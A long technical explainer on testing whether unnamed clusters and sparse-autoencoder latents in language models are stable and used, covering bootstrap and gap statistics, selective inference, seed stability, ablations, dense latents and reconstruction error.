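| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 6.25 | 0.58 |

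The blog post *using bootstrap in cluster analysis* gives the usual rule, which is to stop at the first K for which Gap(K) is at least Gap(K + 1) − s, where s is the standard error of the simulated results for K + 1. If s is 0.05, the rule doesn't stop at one cluster, because Gap(1) is 0 and Gap(2) − s is 0.87. It stops at two, because Gap(2) is 0.92 and Gap(3) − s is 0.53. The rule can also stop at K = 1, meaning that the data show no clusters. The silhouette method can't give this result because it needs at least two clusters.

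The gap statistic's result depends on the null data. BERT's representations are not evenly distributed, so they could differ greatly from an evenly filled box even if they formed one smooth cloud. A cloud with the same averages and correlations as the real data would be a stricter comparison. The gap statistic also evaluates a whole clustering, so it cannot identify which of 1,000 clusters are real. To assess individual clusters, a researcher could run the bootstrap test on clusters from the smooth cloud too. If 30% of those clusters had an average similarity of 0.75 or more, a score of 0.75 would be weak evidence for a cluster in BERT.

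### Why an ordinary significance test gives false positives

An ordinary test of whether two clusters have different means will find a difference even in pure noise, because the algorithm has already separated the points based on how they differ.

Suppose that 100 numbers are drawn from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an algorithm splits them at 0. The two halves will have means of about −0.8 and 0.8. An ordinary test treats them as two groups of 50 chosen in advance, for which the standard error of the difference is 0.2. The difference of 1.6 is eight standard errors, which gives a p-value of about one in a quadrillion, even though there is only one group.

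Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* with 2,000 simulated datasets, each with 100 points from a single two-dimensional normal distribution. They used an algorithm to form three clusters in each dataset, then compared two chosen at random. The ordinary test produced far too many small p-values.

Splitting the data does not solve the problem. A researcher might cluster one half, train a classifier on the result, use it to assign the other half to clusters, and test only that half. In the example with 100 numbers, the classifier would learn to separate numbers above 0 from those below it. It would again split 100 new numbers into two groups with means about 1.6 apart.

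Gao and colleagues correct the test by comparing the observed difference only with differences that would have led the algorithm to find the same clusters. In one of their examples, the means of two clusters are 4 apart. When they moved the clusters closer together or further apart, the algorithm still found the same two clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. If D is the distance between the means that chance would produce, then

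p = P(D ≥ 4) / P(D ≥ 2.8)

Suppose that chance produces a distance of at least 4 in one case in 10,000 and at least 2.8 in one case in 1,000. The ordinary p-value is 0.0001, but the corrected one is 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1, which is not strong evidence.

The correction works for Ward's method, and *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends it to k-means. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) adapts it to test one feature at a time, which could help a researcher find which of BERT's 768 dimensions separate an unnamed cluster from its sibling.

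These p-values would be only approximate for BERT, because the basic method assumes independent points with normally distributed noise, and several occurrences of the same word are not independent. A small corrected p-value also shows only that the cluster means differ. It can occur even when there is no gap between the clusters, because the two halves of a continuum have different means.

### What the BERT studies checked

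The broad trends held when Sajjad and colleagues used 600 clusters instead of 1,000 and when they used a second sample of words. In both cases they compared how many clusters matched each type of category in each layer. With the second sample, the results for WordNet and LIWC differed slightly, which they attribute to the larger number of proper nouns in that sample.

These checks support the paper's conclusions about layers, but they do not show that any particular cluster recurs. Two clusterings could each have 130 clusters that match a part of speech without sharing any clusters.

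Comparing K = 600 with K = 1,000 could not show that a cluster is stable, because both clusterings come from the same merger tree. Going from 1,000 clusters to 600 takes 400 mergers, which can involve at most 800 of the original clusters. At least 200 clusters must therefore stay the same, whether or not they would survive a change in the data.

The second sample is more informative because its words are different and rarer. Because the words are different, the researchers could not match clusters by their members. To look for a particular cluster, they could have used a classifier to assign the new words to the old clusters, then checked whether the words assigned to that cluster also grouped together when the new words were clustered on their own.

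### Whether SAE latents return with a new random seed

Ward's method gives the same clusters every time it runs on the same data, but SAE training starts from random values set by a number called the seed, so researchers can train an SAE again with another seed and see which latents reappear.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the seed. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

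To compare the SAEs, the researchers paired each latent in one with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner for both types of vector and a similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

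Adding more seeds increased the number of matches only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger SAEs shared fewer latents, while longer training increased the overlap. An older type of SAE was more consistent than the newer type used in the main experiments, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. A low percentage is therefore partly due to the SAE and doesn't measure how many of the language model's concepts are unreal.

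Latents that did not reappear with other seeds were often still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and scored each description by how well it distinguished texts that activate the latent from texts that do not. Latents that appeared with more seeds had higher scores on average, but many that appeared with only one also scored well. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose selected this example for its high score, so it does not show how common such latents are.

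The most frequently active latents tended to appear with every seed, and the least active with only one. However, a significant number of the latents without a counterpart were active more often than typical shared ones.

### How SAEs of different sizes divide the same space

Changing the size of an SAE also changes its latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They then added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. A latent that improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions carried information the smaller SAE had lacked, while one that made them worse mostly repeated information it already had.

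Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, which had 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher. A small SAE may therefore lack a latent simply because it has too few latents to include it.

Larger SAEs also combine concepts that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". SAE training favours the second solution because it needs only one active latent per object.

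To test this on a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of one with 49,152 latents. The second SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts, including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. The parts account for only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors, but they resemble latents from smaller SAEs.

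"Blue", "square" and "blue square" can thus all describe real structure even though no single SAE contains all three. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the SAE size that suits the task. If an unnamed latent is missing from an SAE of another size, that is weak evidence against it. A researcher should first check whether it has split into several latents or become part of a larger combination.

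### Stability and interpretability in a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook tested whether stable latents from the protein model Boltz-1 were much more likely to be interpretable, in which case researchers could use stability to decide which ones to examine. They trained SAEs with three seeds and defined a latent's stability as the average cosine similarity between its decoder vector and those of its partners in the other two SAEs.

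Of the 141 latents in the researchers' intruder test, 17 had a stability of at least 0.5, and nine of these passed (53%). Only eight of the other 124 passed (6.5%). Before choosing this panel, the researchers had compared stable and unstable latents that were active equally often. They found no difference, because both groups consisted of frequently active latents, almost none of which were clearly interpretable. A broader sample did show a link between stability and interpretability, partly because latents for single amino acids are both stable and easy to interpret. The 53% comes from their next panel, which focused on less active latents, where they already knew from an earlier analysis that the link was strongest.

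Across 735 latents that were the best match for a known concept in their layer, stability correlated at 0.51 with how well the latent detected the concept. Within each type of concept, such as amino acids or protein functions, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19. The overall correlation is higher largely because amino acids are easier to detect and their latents are more likely to reappear with a new seed.

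A simpler measure worked better than stability. For each latent, Jedryszek and Crook calculated the share of its active positions occupied by the most common amino acid among them. Of the 17 latents that ranked highest on this measure, 12 passed the intruder test, compared with nine for stability. The measure also requires only one SAE. It may have done well partly because the judge relied heavily on amino acids.

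Keeping only the stable latents would also have removed some of the study's best-supported discoveries. Four latents for zinc binding and one for a three-amino-acid motif had stabilities between 0.21 and 0.41, even though protein annotations or sequences confirmed what they detect. The researchers checked whether the other SAEs represented the same concepts with groups of latents instead of single ones, but found no evidence that they did. Stability can still help researchers decide which latents to examine first.

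### Stable artefacts and unstable continua

A cluster can be stable because of the text or the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Some of XLM-R's clusters contain words that share a fragment, such as "ome". The tokenizer splits these words the same way every time, so such a cluster would probably return in every bootstrap sample. To test this explanation, a researcher could add words that contain the same letters but are split elsewhere by the tokenizer. If these words stay out of the cluster, the shared fragment probably holds it together. Similarly, every bootstrap sample of the BERT data would preserve any pattern peculiar to news text.

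An unstable cluster may be part of a real continuum. Suppose a model arranges the years from 1900 to 1999 along a line and the algorithm cuts them into groups of ten. One sample might produce a cluster for 1920 to 1929, and the next might produce clusters for 1915 to 1924 and 1925 to 1934. The original cluster shares five years with each of these, out of 15 in total, so its similarity to each is 0.33 and it counts as dissolved, even though the order of the years has not changed.

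A researcher can check for a continuum by testing whether the cluster and its neighbours form a stable larger group, and whether the members keep the same order from one sample to the next. If both are true, position along the continuum describes the structure better than cluster membership does. Akhanli and Hennig (2020), in *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters by aggregation of calibrated clustering validity*, argue more generally that the best clustering of the same data depends on the criterion used, and that the choice of criterion depends on the purpose. For example, ten-year groups might suit a study of how a model represents decades, but their boundaries would be arbitrary in a study of how it orders time.

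## Testing whether the model uses an unnamed cluster

A stable cluster shows that certain representations lie close together, but it doesn't show that the model uses what they have in common. BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews is an extreme case, because its classifier receives only the last-layer representation of a special marker at the start of the input. A cluster of words in that layer can be coherent and appear in every bootstrap sample without affecting the answer.

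Some directions in a model's representations look meaningless to anyone who reads the words that activate them, yet they affect how certain the model's predictions are. To find out whether a model uses a cluster, a researcher therefore has to change the representations and measure how the output changes.

### Removing a cluster's direction

The usual intervention takes the mean v of the cluster's members as the cluster's direction and removes it from a representation h by orthogonal projection, the same subtraction that Lasri and colleagues used to erase grammatical number:

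h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

Suppose a model with two-dimensional representations classifies a review as positive if the first coordinate is above 0, and one review lies at (3, 4). If the mean of its cluster is (0, 2), projecting out the mean's direction moves the review to (3, 0). This is a large change, but the first coordinate is still 3, so the answer stays positive. If the mean is (2, 2), the projection moves the review to (−0.5, 0.5), and the answer changes to negative.

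In the second case, the removal reversed the answer instead of leaving the model undecided. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* reports an example from RoBERTa in which removing one concept from each film review's representation lowered accuracy from about 87% to 5.9%. Guessing between the two possible answers would still be right about half of the time, so the removal must have changed most answers from right to wrong.

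These accuracies come from a separate classifier trained on the original representations, not from RoBERTa's own output. For Llama and Qwen, this classifier received the average of all the token representations, an average that the models do not use to produce their answers. The test therefore provides only indirect evidence of what the models use.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Almost any large enough change to a representation will affect the output, so researchers compare the effect of changing it along the cluster's direction with the effect of changing it along random directions. The changes have to be equally large, which projecting out each direction doesn't guarantee. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for only about 3.6% of a representation's length, so projecting it out changes very little. If a cluster's mean points in nearly the same direction as its members,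 projecting it out removes most of each member's vector.

In their 2024 work on explaining predictions, Yu and colleagues made the sizes equal by subtracting whole vectors. From the representation that RoBERTa's classifier receives, they subtracted either the mean of the most relevant cluster or a random vector of the same length:

| Task | Original accuracy | After subtracting the cluster mean | After subtracting a random vector | Answers changed, cluster mean | Answers changed, random vector |
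|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 96.1% | 44.0% | 0.14% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 91.9% | 46.4% | 0.13% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 88.1% | 8.8% | 0.55% |

The cluster means clearly matter more than random vectors. However, the first two tasks have only two answers, so accuracies of 56% and 52% are close to guessing. Subtracting a cluster's mean from one of its members removes whatever the members share, including anything they also share with members of other clusters. In this model, 95% of the last-layer clusters for film reviews were almost entirely positive or almost entirely negative. The subtraction could therefore remove the sentiment itself, regardless of what distinguishes that cluster from others of the same sentiment.

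The effect was much smaller on the third task. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information is spread over several clusters. This would fit Durrani and colleagues' earlier finding that no clusters were tied to the answers in this task.

Another cluster's direction is a stricter control than a random direction. In the cross-layer study, removing a representation's own concept did more damage than removing another concept in eight of nine settings. For an unnamed cluster, the best comparison would be a cluster whose members lead to the same answer. A researcher could also first subtract the average of all representations from each cluster's mean, so that the direction contains only what sets the cluster apart.

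Work on SAEs shows how much the choice of control can matter. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts that Gurnee replaced a model's representations with an SAE's approximations of them, and that this harmed the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Two later studies made the random changes point along the difference between two real representations, and the SAE's errors no longer did more harm than the random changes. A model may be less sensitive to directions in which its representations rarely vary, which would make an arbitrary random direction a weak control.

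### Swapping members with similar words

Removal can also produce a vector that the model would never compute itself, and the model's response to that vector may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Researchers can reduce this problem by swapping real representations. They replace a cluster member's representation with that of a non-member in a comparable sentence, matching the two words as closely as possible for frequency, word class and position. As a control, they also replace it with another member's.

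The cluster in the earlier example contains "circa", "since" and "January", which a year can follow. In "The castle was built circa", a researcher could replace the representation of "circa" first with that of "since" and then with that of "beside", which is outside the cluster. If a year remains likely after the first swap but not after the second, the model is probably using something that the cluster's members share. A single pair of words is weak evidence, because a swap changes everything about the word, not just the property behind the cluster. Over many pairs, the other differences should partly average out.

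As with the intervention on grammatical number, a swap can affect predictions at other positions only if it is made before the last layer.

### Large effects in RoBERTa, smaller ones in Llama and Qwen

In their 2026 study of learned vectors, Yu and colleagues applied orthogonal projection to the last layer of four models. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for each task, but gave Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B only a prompt. The table shows the average change in the model's confidence after the removal, followed by the share of answers that changed:

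| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (four answers) | 0.749; 88% | 0.726; 88% | 0.028; 35% | 0.195; 20% |
| Film reviews (two answers) | 0.495; 48% | 0.493; 46% | 0.060; 37% | 0.090; 8% |
| Toxic comments (two answers) | 0.479; 50% | 0.466; 44% | 0.123; 14% | 0.168; 16% |

The values for BERT and RoBERTa are close to those expected if the removal had erased everything the classifier uses. A classifier that goes from near certainty to guessing loses about 0.75 in confidence with four equally likely answers and about 0.5 with two. All six values are within 0.04 of these figures. The removed direction is clearly important, but the result doesn't show that it represents one specific concept rather than several that the model may use.

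Llama's results are harder to interpret. On news topics, its confidence changed by only 0.028 on average, but 35% of its answers changed. This can happen if the model gives several answers almost the same probability, so that a tiny shift puts another one first. Concepts from k-means also changed 35% of Llama's answers, but changed its confidence by just 0.010. Judged by confidence alone, the k-means concepts would seem to matter about a third as much.

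In Qwen, the average change in confidence is almost the same as the share of changed answers. This would fit a model that is nearly certain of every answer, where the removal completely reverses a few answers and hardly affects the rest. Almost no individual text would then show a change close to the average.

A small effect can also mean that other directions carry the same information. In a further experiment on news topics with a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, Yu and colleagues found that switching off the most active SAE latent changed confidence by 0.030, while switching off the five most active changed it by 0.207, almost seven times as much. Testing latents one at a time would have made each seem nearly irrelevant. A researcher who finds a small effect for one cluster can therefore remove it together with its sibling and other close neighbours before concluding that the model doesn't use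 it.

In the same experiment, the measured effect depended heavily on the method of removal. When the researchers grouped the tokens that had the same most active latent and projected out the group's mean, confidence changed by 0.338, compared with 0.030 when they removed the latent itself. In Gemma-3-4B the order was reversed, with 0.021 for the group's mean and 0.197 for the latent. Because an effect size is specific to the intervention, studies that use different interventions are hard to compare.

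Fine-tuning is another likely reason for the gap between the models. Durrani and colleagues found that it can make a model's clusters correspond to the answers to the task. A general model's last layer has to prepare a choice among tens of thousands of tokens, so its clusters may reflect many differences irrelevant to the task. The study varied model size, design and fine-tuning together, so it cannot separate their effects.

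### Whether units that are easy to describe matter more

Researchers had already asked in image recognition whether the parts of a network that people can describe are also the ones it needs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three networks, which classified handwritten digits, small photographs and the large ImageNet photo collection. They measured how strongly each unit, a neuron or a group of neurons that detect the same pattern, favours one class:

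selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most on average, and μ₂ is its average activity for all the others. A unit with an average of 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1, and a person would readily call it a cat unit.

The researchers then set each unit's activity to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. If selective units were more important, selectivity and damage would rise together. In the digit network, the rank correlation between them was only 0.095. In the network for small photographs it was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less, although most of this effect came from the early layers and later layers showed no relationship. The researchers also found no sign that selective units mattered more in the ImageNet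 network. The conclusion was the same with a second measure, which also gives high scores to units that carry information about several classes.

These experiments measured the loss in accuracy over all classes together. A unit that is essential for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes could look unimportant, because losing that class completely would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. Morcos and colleagues also point out that they tested selectivity for classes and not for features such as colours or textures, so their result may not extend to these. The result does show that a unit that is easy to name is not necessarily important, and that a search limited to selective units can miss much of what a network relies on.

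Studies of language models have found similar mismatches. The cross-layer study compared different starting points for its learned vectors. Removing the concepts from ordinary k-means did the most damage in seven of 12 settings, but language-model judges slightly preferred the concepts from a variant that compares only the directions of vectors. In the 2026 study by Yu and colleagues, the judges ranked k-means concepts best for Llama on news topics, although removing those concepts changed confidence by only 0.010. The judges agreed poorly in that case, so it is weak evidence on its own.

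### Dense latents and the suspicion that they were artefacts

The clearest example of a model using unreadable structure comes from SAEs. Researchers usually hope that each latent will respond to one specific thing, but many SAEs also contain dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on more than half. The tokens that activate a dense latent have no obvious theme. Some researchers suspected that dense latents were by-products of training and tried to remove them with extra penalties.

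Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, mainly with SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They removed all the directions that the dense latents cover from the model's layer 25 representations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

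This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the representations and are not accidents of training, but it doesn't show that the model uses what they reflect.

The researchers also found that dense latents tend to come in opposite pairs. For each latent i, they looked for the partner j that gives the highest value of

cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j)

If both cosines are −0.95, their product is 0.90. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers found that scores approached 1 only for opposite pairs.

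The latents come in pairs because a latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can rise above or fall below a midpoint. A person who tries to label only one sees half of the scale, as if they were shown only temperatures above 10 degrees and had to work out what those readings have in common.

### What dense latents do

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes:

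| Class | What the latents track or affect | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with that distance |
| Context-binding | Whichever of two topics is currently active in a text | Steering the model's continuation |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which control certainty | Ablation |
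| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | The tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses |
| Meaningful words | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Prediction from parts of speech |
| Principal component | The direction in which representations vary most | Similarity to that direction |

The position latents show why a useful quantity might be active almost everywhere. A model always needs some information about its position in a sentence, for example to predict a full stop. When the researchers inserted artificial line breaks, the latents for paragraph position did not respond, so they seem to follow real paragraph boundaries.

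The latents for meaningful words resemble a compositional cluster. Single parts of speech, such as "verb", predicted their activity poorly, but a union of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs did much better. A researcher who tested only one standard tag at a time would have called these latents unaligned.

The nullspace latents are the best example of a function that no list of activating words could reveal. A language model multiplies its final representation by an unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Some directions in the representation have almost no effect on these scores. About 40% of the dense latents in layer 25 had a substantial part of their encoder vector in the ten directions with the least effect, and the tokens these latents promoted were mostly ones that rarely appeared in the training data.

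These directions favour no word, but they can still make the model's prediction less certain through normalisation, a step just before the unembedding matrix that rescales the whole representation to a standard size. Suppose a representation has one component of 3 that affects the scores and a second of 4 that does not. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the first component to 0.6. Without the second component, the length would be 3 and the first component would become 1. If the difference between the scores of two possible next words is three times the rescaled first component, the second component lowers the leading word's probability from about 95% to about 86%.

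Sun and colleagues found this effect in Gemma. The combined activation of one pair of nullspace latents closely followed the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how widely probability is spread over possible next tokens. Ablating the pair lowered the entropy. Most of that drop disappeared when the researchers kept the rescaling factor fixed during the ablation, as expected if the pair worked through normalisation. Other nullspace latents had hardly any effect on entropy, and their function is still unknown.

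The context-binding latents are the most unusual class because their meaning appears to change from text to text. One opposite pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test such pairs, the researchers had Gemma continue a text, once normally and once with its representations pushed towards each latent. A second model judged which of the two topics each continuation resembled. For several pairs, the push usually moved the continuation towards the expected topic. The judge rated 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when comparing them with passages from the same text, and 53% to 80% when comparing them with passages from other texts.

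If this interpretation is right, no fixed label can describe these latents. The researchers acknowledge that the latents might instead represent a general property that is hard to put into words. They also pushed along the latent's direction at twice its earlier activation in the text, so the test shows the direction's effect at an unusual strength, which may differ from its effect in ordinary text.

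Sun and colleagues state that they have explained less than half of the dense latents. Even fewer have a demonstrated effect on the output, because the evidence for some classes is only correlational, and the principal-component latents have a place in the geometry but no known meaning. Some of the remaining dense latents may be noisy mixtures of ordinary features. The title's claim is therefore well supported for certain latents, especially the pair that affects entropy, but not for dense latents in general.

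### The part that SAEs leave out

Explaining every latent in an SAE would not explain the whole representation, because the part the SAE fails to reproduce, its reconstruction error, has no latents to inspect. Engels and colleagues studied this error in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They first tested how much of the error a linear function of the original representation could predict. A missing latent would leave an error that such a function can predict. Suppose that an SAE for two-dimensional representations has learned only the horizontal direction. It reconstructs both (3, 2) and (3, 4) as (3, 0), so the error is always the vertical coordinate, which is a linear function of the representation. Other errors are nonlinear. If an SAE keeps activations of 1 or more and sets smaller ones to zero, the error is 0 for an activation of 3 but 0.5 for an activation of 0.5.

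Linear functions explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. They explained more of the variation in the error's size, 70% to 95% in most layers. Larger SAEs made large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers, the linear part of the error shrank as SAEs grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant if the number of active latents per token also did. In some other layers, the nonlinear part shrank slightly too. Engels and colleagues infer that larger SAEs pick up missing features from the linear part, and that the nonlinear part may not consist of such features. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable.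 These differences are in the expected direction but small.

The model uses both parts, including the one that resists explanation. When the researchers added either part back to the SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear part had limited success. A better method for choosing each token's activations lowered the total unexplained variation by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs on earlier components of the model predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small set of always-available directions to SAEs. The later paper on dense latents, which has two of the same authors, also calls for designs that accommodate dense structure.

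An SAE cannot always show whether the model uses an unnamed cluster, because clustering uses the full representation, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If a cluster has no matching latents, a researcher can replace its members with their SAE reconstructions and cluster again. If the members no longer cluster together, the cluster may depend on information in the reconstruction error.

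### Describing a latent by its weights

All of these tests start with something that people have failed to describe from the words that activate it. Another approach is to describe it by what it does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, derive such descriptions from the model's weights, without running any text through it. They multiply a latent's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens that the latent promotes. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "coldest". Multiplying the encoder vector by the matrix of token embeddings gives the tokens that tend to activate the latent.

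Liu and Deng note that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already used promoted tokens to improve descriptions written by a language model. Liu and Deng add a measure of how a latent can affect attention, the mechanism by which a token's representation takes in information from other tokens. In each attention head, every token has a query and a key, and information flows most strongly where a query matches a key. They calculate how much a latent would change the queries or keys in the next layer. A latent can therefore have a clear role in directing information even if it promotes no recognisable words.

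The researchers count a latent as semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its influence is concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma models met all three criteria for promoted tokens. This figure depends heavily on the cut-offs, which the researchers set at the median of one layer, so it does not measure how many latents have a meaning.

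In Gemma, latents without a clear token meaning usually had a greater potential influence on attention. The same was true in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but in some of its early layers, latents that recognise particular input tokens had greater potential influence. Llama's early latents also promoted almost no coherent sets of output tokens, so most of these latents would have seemed meaningless to someone who looked only at the tokens they promoted.

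The researchers tested their predictions by ablation. They paired each semantic latent with a non-semantic one from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of the same length. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the semantic latent changed the score of that latent's top token more than removing the non-semantic one did. This confirms that the weights can be used to predict which token a latent affects, but it doesn't show that semantic latents matter more overall, because the test measured only the semantic latent's own token. In the median pair of each corresponding test for attention, removing the latent with a predicted role in queries changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing its matched counterpart.

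A researcher could similarly describe a cluster in a late layer of a model that predicts the next word by subtracting the average of all representations from the cluster's mean and multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix. If the cluster contained "circa", "since" and "January", the highest-scoring tokens should include years. If it resembled Gemma's nullspace latents, the highest-scoring tokens would all be obscure, and the researcher would have to measure the entropy of the model's predictions to find out what the cluster does.

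## What to keep, set aside and report

Some clusters still have no known meaning after all these tests. Researchers can discard them, keep them as possible discoveries, or postpone interpreting them and test only whether they affect the model. The choice depends on the purpose, because the most harmful error is a wrong label in a library of concepts but a missed pattern in a safety audit.

### Filtering, keeping and judging by effect

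Guide Labs argues that some clusters come from "incidental lexical overlap rather than shared meaning", so it filtered the clusters behind Atlas, the concept library in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. For each of 80,000 clusters, it sampled tags from the centre, from the edge and at random, and had a language model rate the coherence of ten tags at a time from 1 to 10. It kept a cluster only if it scored at least 9 at the centre, 8 in the random sample and 7 at the edge. About 17,000 clusters (21%) failed.

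Strict filtering suits a library because later work relies on its entries. Guide Labs used Atlas to label about 11 billion pieces of text and trained its model Steerling-8B on them, so one bad concept could have put wrong labels on many training examples. But a filter can also remove good concepts. The developers collected tags generously at the start because they could not recover a missing concept later, and a real concept lost to the filter is just as hard to recover. One language model wrote the tags, rated the clusters and named those that passed, so a pattern it could not recognise had little chance of getting through. The study with human raters covered only concepts that passed the filter, so it can't show how many of the other 17,000 a person would have recognised.

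If the purpose is to describe what a model represents, filtering would limit the description to what people already understand. Peng and colleagues' argument for discovery favours keeping a broad list, but it covers only concepts that people recognise once they see them. The only support for keeping clusters that nobody understands is Dalvi and colleagues' untested suggestion that they may reflect relations beyond human comprehension. Still, keeping these clusters has little downside if the researcher records each one's members, layer and test results so that others can return to it.

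*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* takes the third approach. This 2025 paper selects latents that are relevant to a task over those that "merely look interpretable". It uses knockoffs, artificial copies that have the same statistical relations to the other latents as the originals but no connection of their own to the task. The researcher scores each latent by how much more it helps to predict the task's correct answers than its knockoff does. An irrelevant latent is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the researcher can use the number of strongly negative scores to estimate how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Suppose 129 latents score above a cut-off and 11 score equally far below zero. The usual formula adds one to the negative count as a precaution and estimates the false share as (11 + 1)/129, or 9.3%.

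The paper gives the example of reporting 129 discoveries of which at most 10% are false, but this limit applies to the average over many repetitions of the study, so any one list could exceed it. Knockoffs test only whether a latent predicts the correct answers, so a researcher still needs an intervention such as ablation to judge the latent's effect on the model.

Judging clusters by their effect suits an audit for dangerous behaviour, because a direction that changes what the model does matters even if no one can name it, as with the dense latents that affect Gemma's certainty. However, an intervention reveals only effects on the behaviour the auditor tests. A cluster involved in a rare dangerous behaviour could look unused in ordinary text, so an auditor has reason to keep apparently unused clusters too.

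### From test results to a decision

| Test results | What to do | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Named and tested | Use the label within the limits of the tests | The label, its scores and known exceptions |
| Named but untested | Treat the label as a hypothesis and test it before relying on it | The label, marked as untested |
| Unnamed, stable and used | Keep the cluster and study it before other unnamed ones | "Unexplained", with the size of its effect |
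| Unnamed, stable and unused | Keep a record and test it on other tasks | "Unexplained", with the tasks tested |
| Unstable | Look for a continuum or a better K before interpreting it | "Unstable", with its similarity score |

A concept library would include only clusters from the first row, while an audit would prioritize those in the third. An unstable item can still be worth keeping if independent evidence supports it, as it does for the protein model's zinc latents.

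The table below combines what Dalvi and colleagues found about their example clusters with invented test results, because they did not run most of these tests. "Similarity" is the average Jaccard similarity over bootstrap samples, and a value of 0.75 or more counts as stable.

| Cluster | Actual finding | Hypothetical results | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound words | People see what the words share | Similarity 0.88; judges using the label sort 92% of new words correctly | Named and tested |
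| Verb forms | Several verb tags together describe it | Similarity 0.81; "verbs" fits new members, but a more specific label, "verbs of movement", does not | Keep "verbs" as a tested but incomplete label |
| Patternless | Researchers found no common property | Similarity 0.79; swapping members for similar non-members changes predictions much more than swapping them for other members | Unnamed, stable and used |

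Without the hypothetical results, the compound cluster would count as named but untested. The label "verbs" fits the second cluster but also fits BERT's many other verb clusters, so reporting only this label would make the cluster look better understood than it is. If the patternless cluster had a similarity of 0.45 instead of 0.79, there would be little point in looking for a meaning shared by exactly those words.

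### How many clusters remain unexplained

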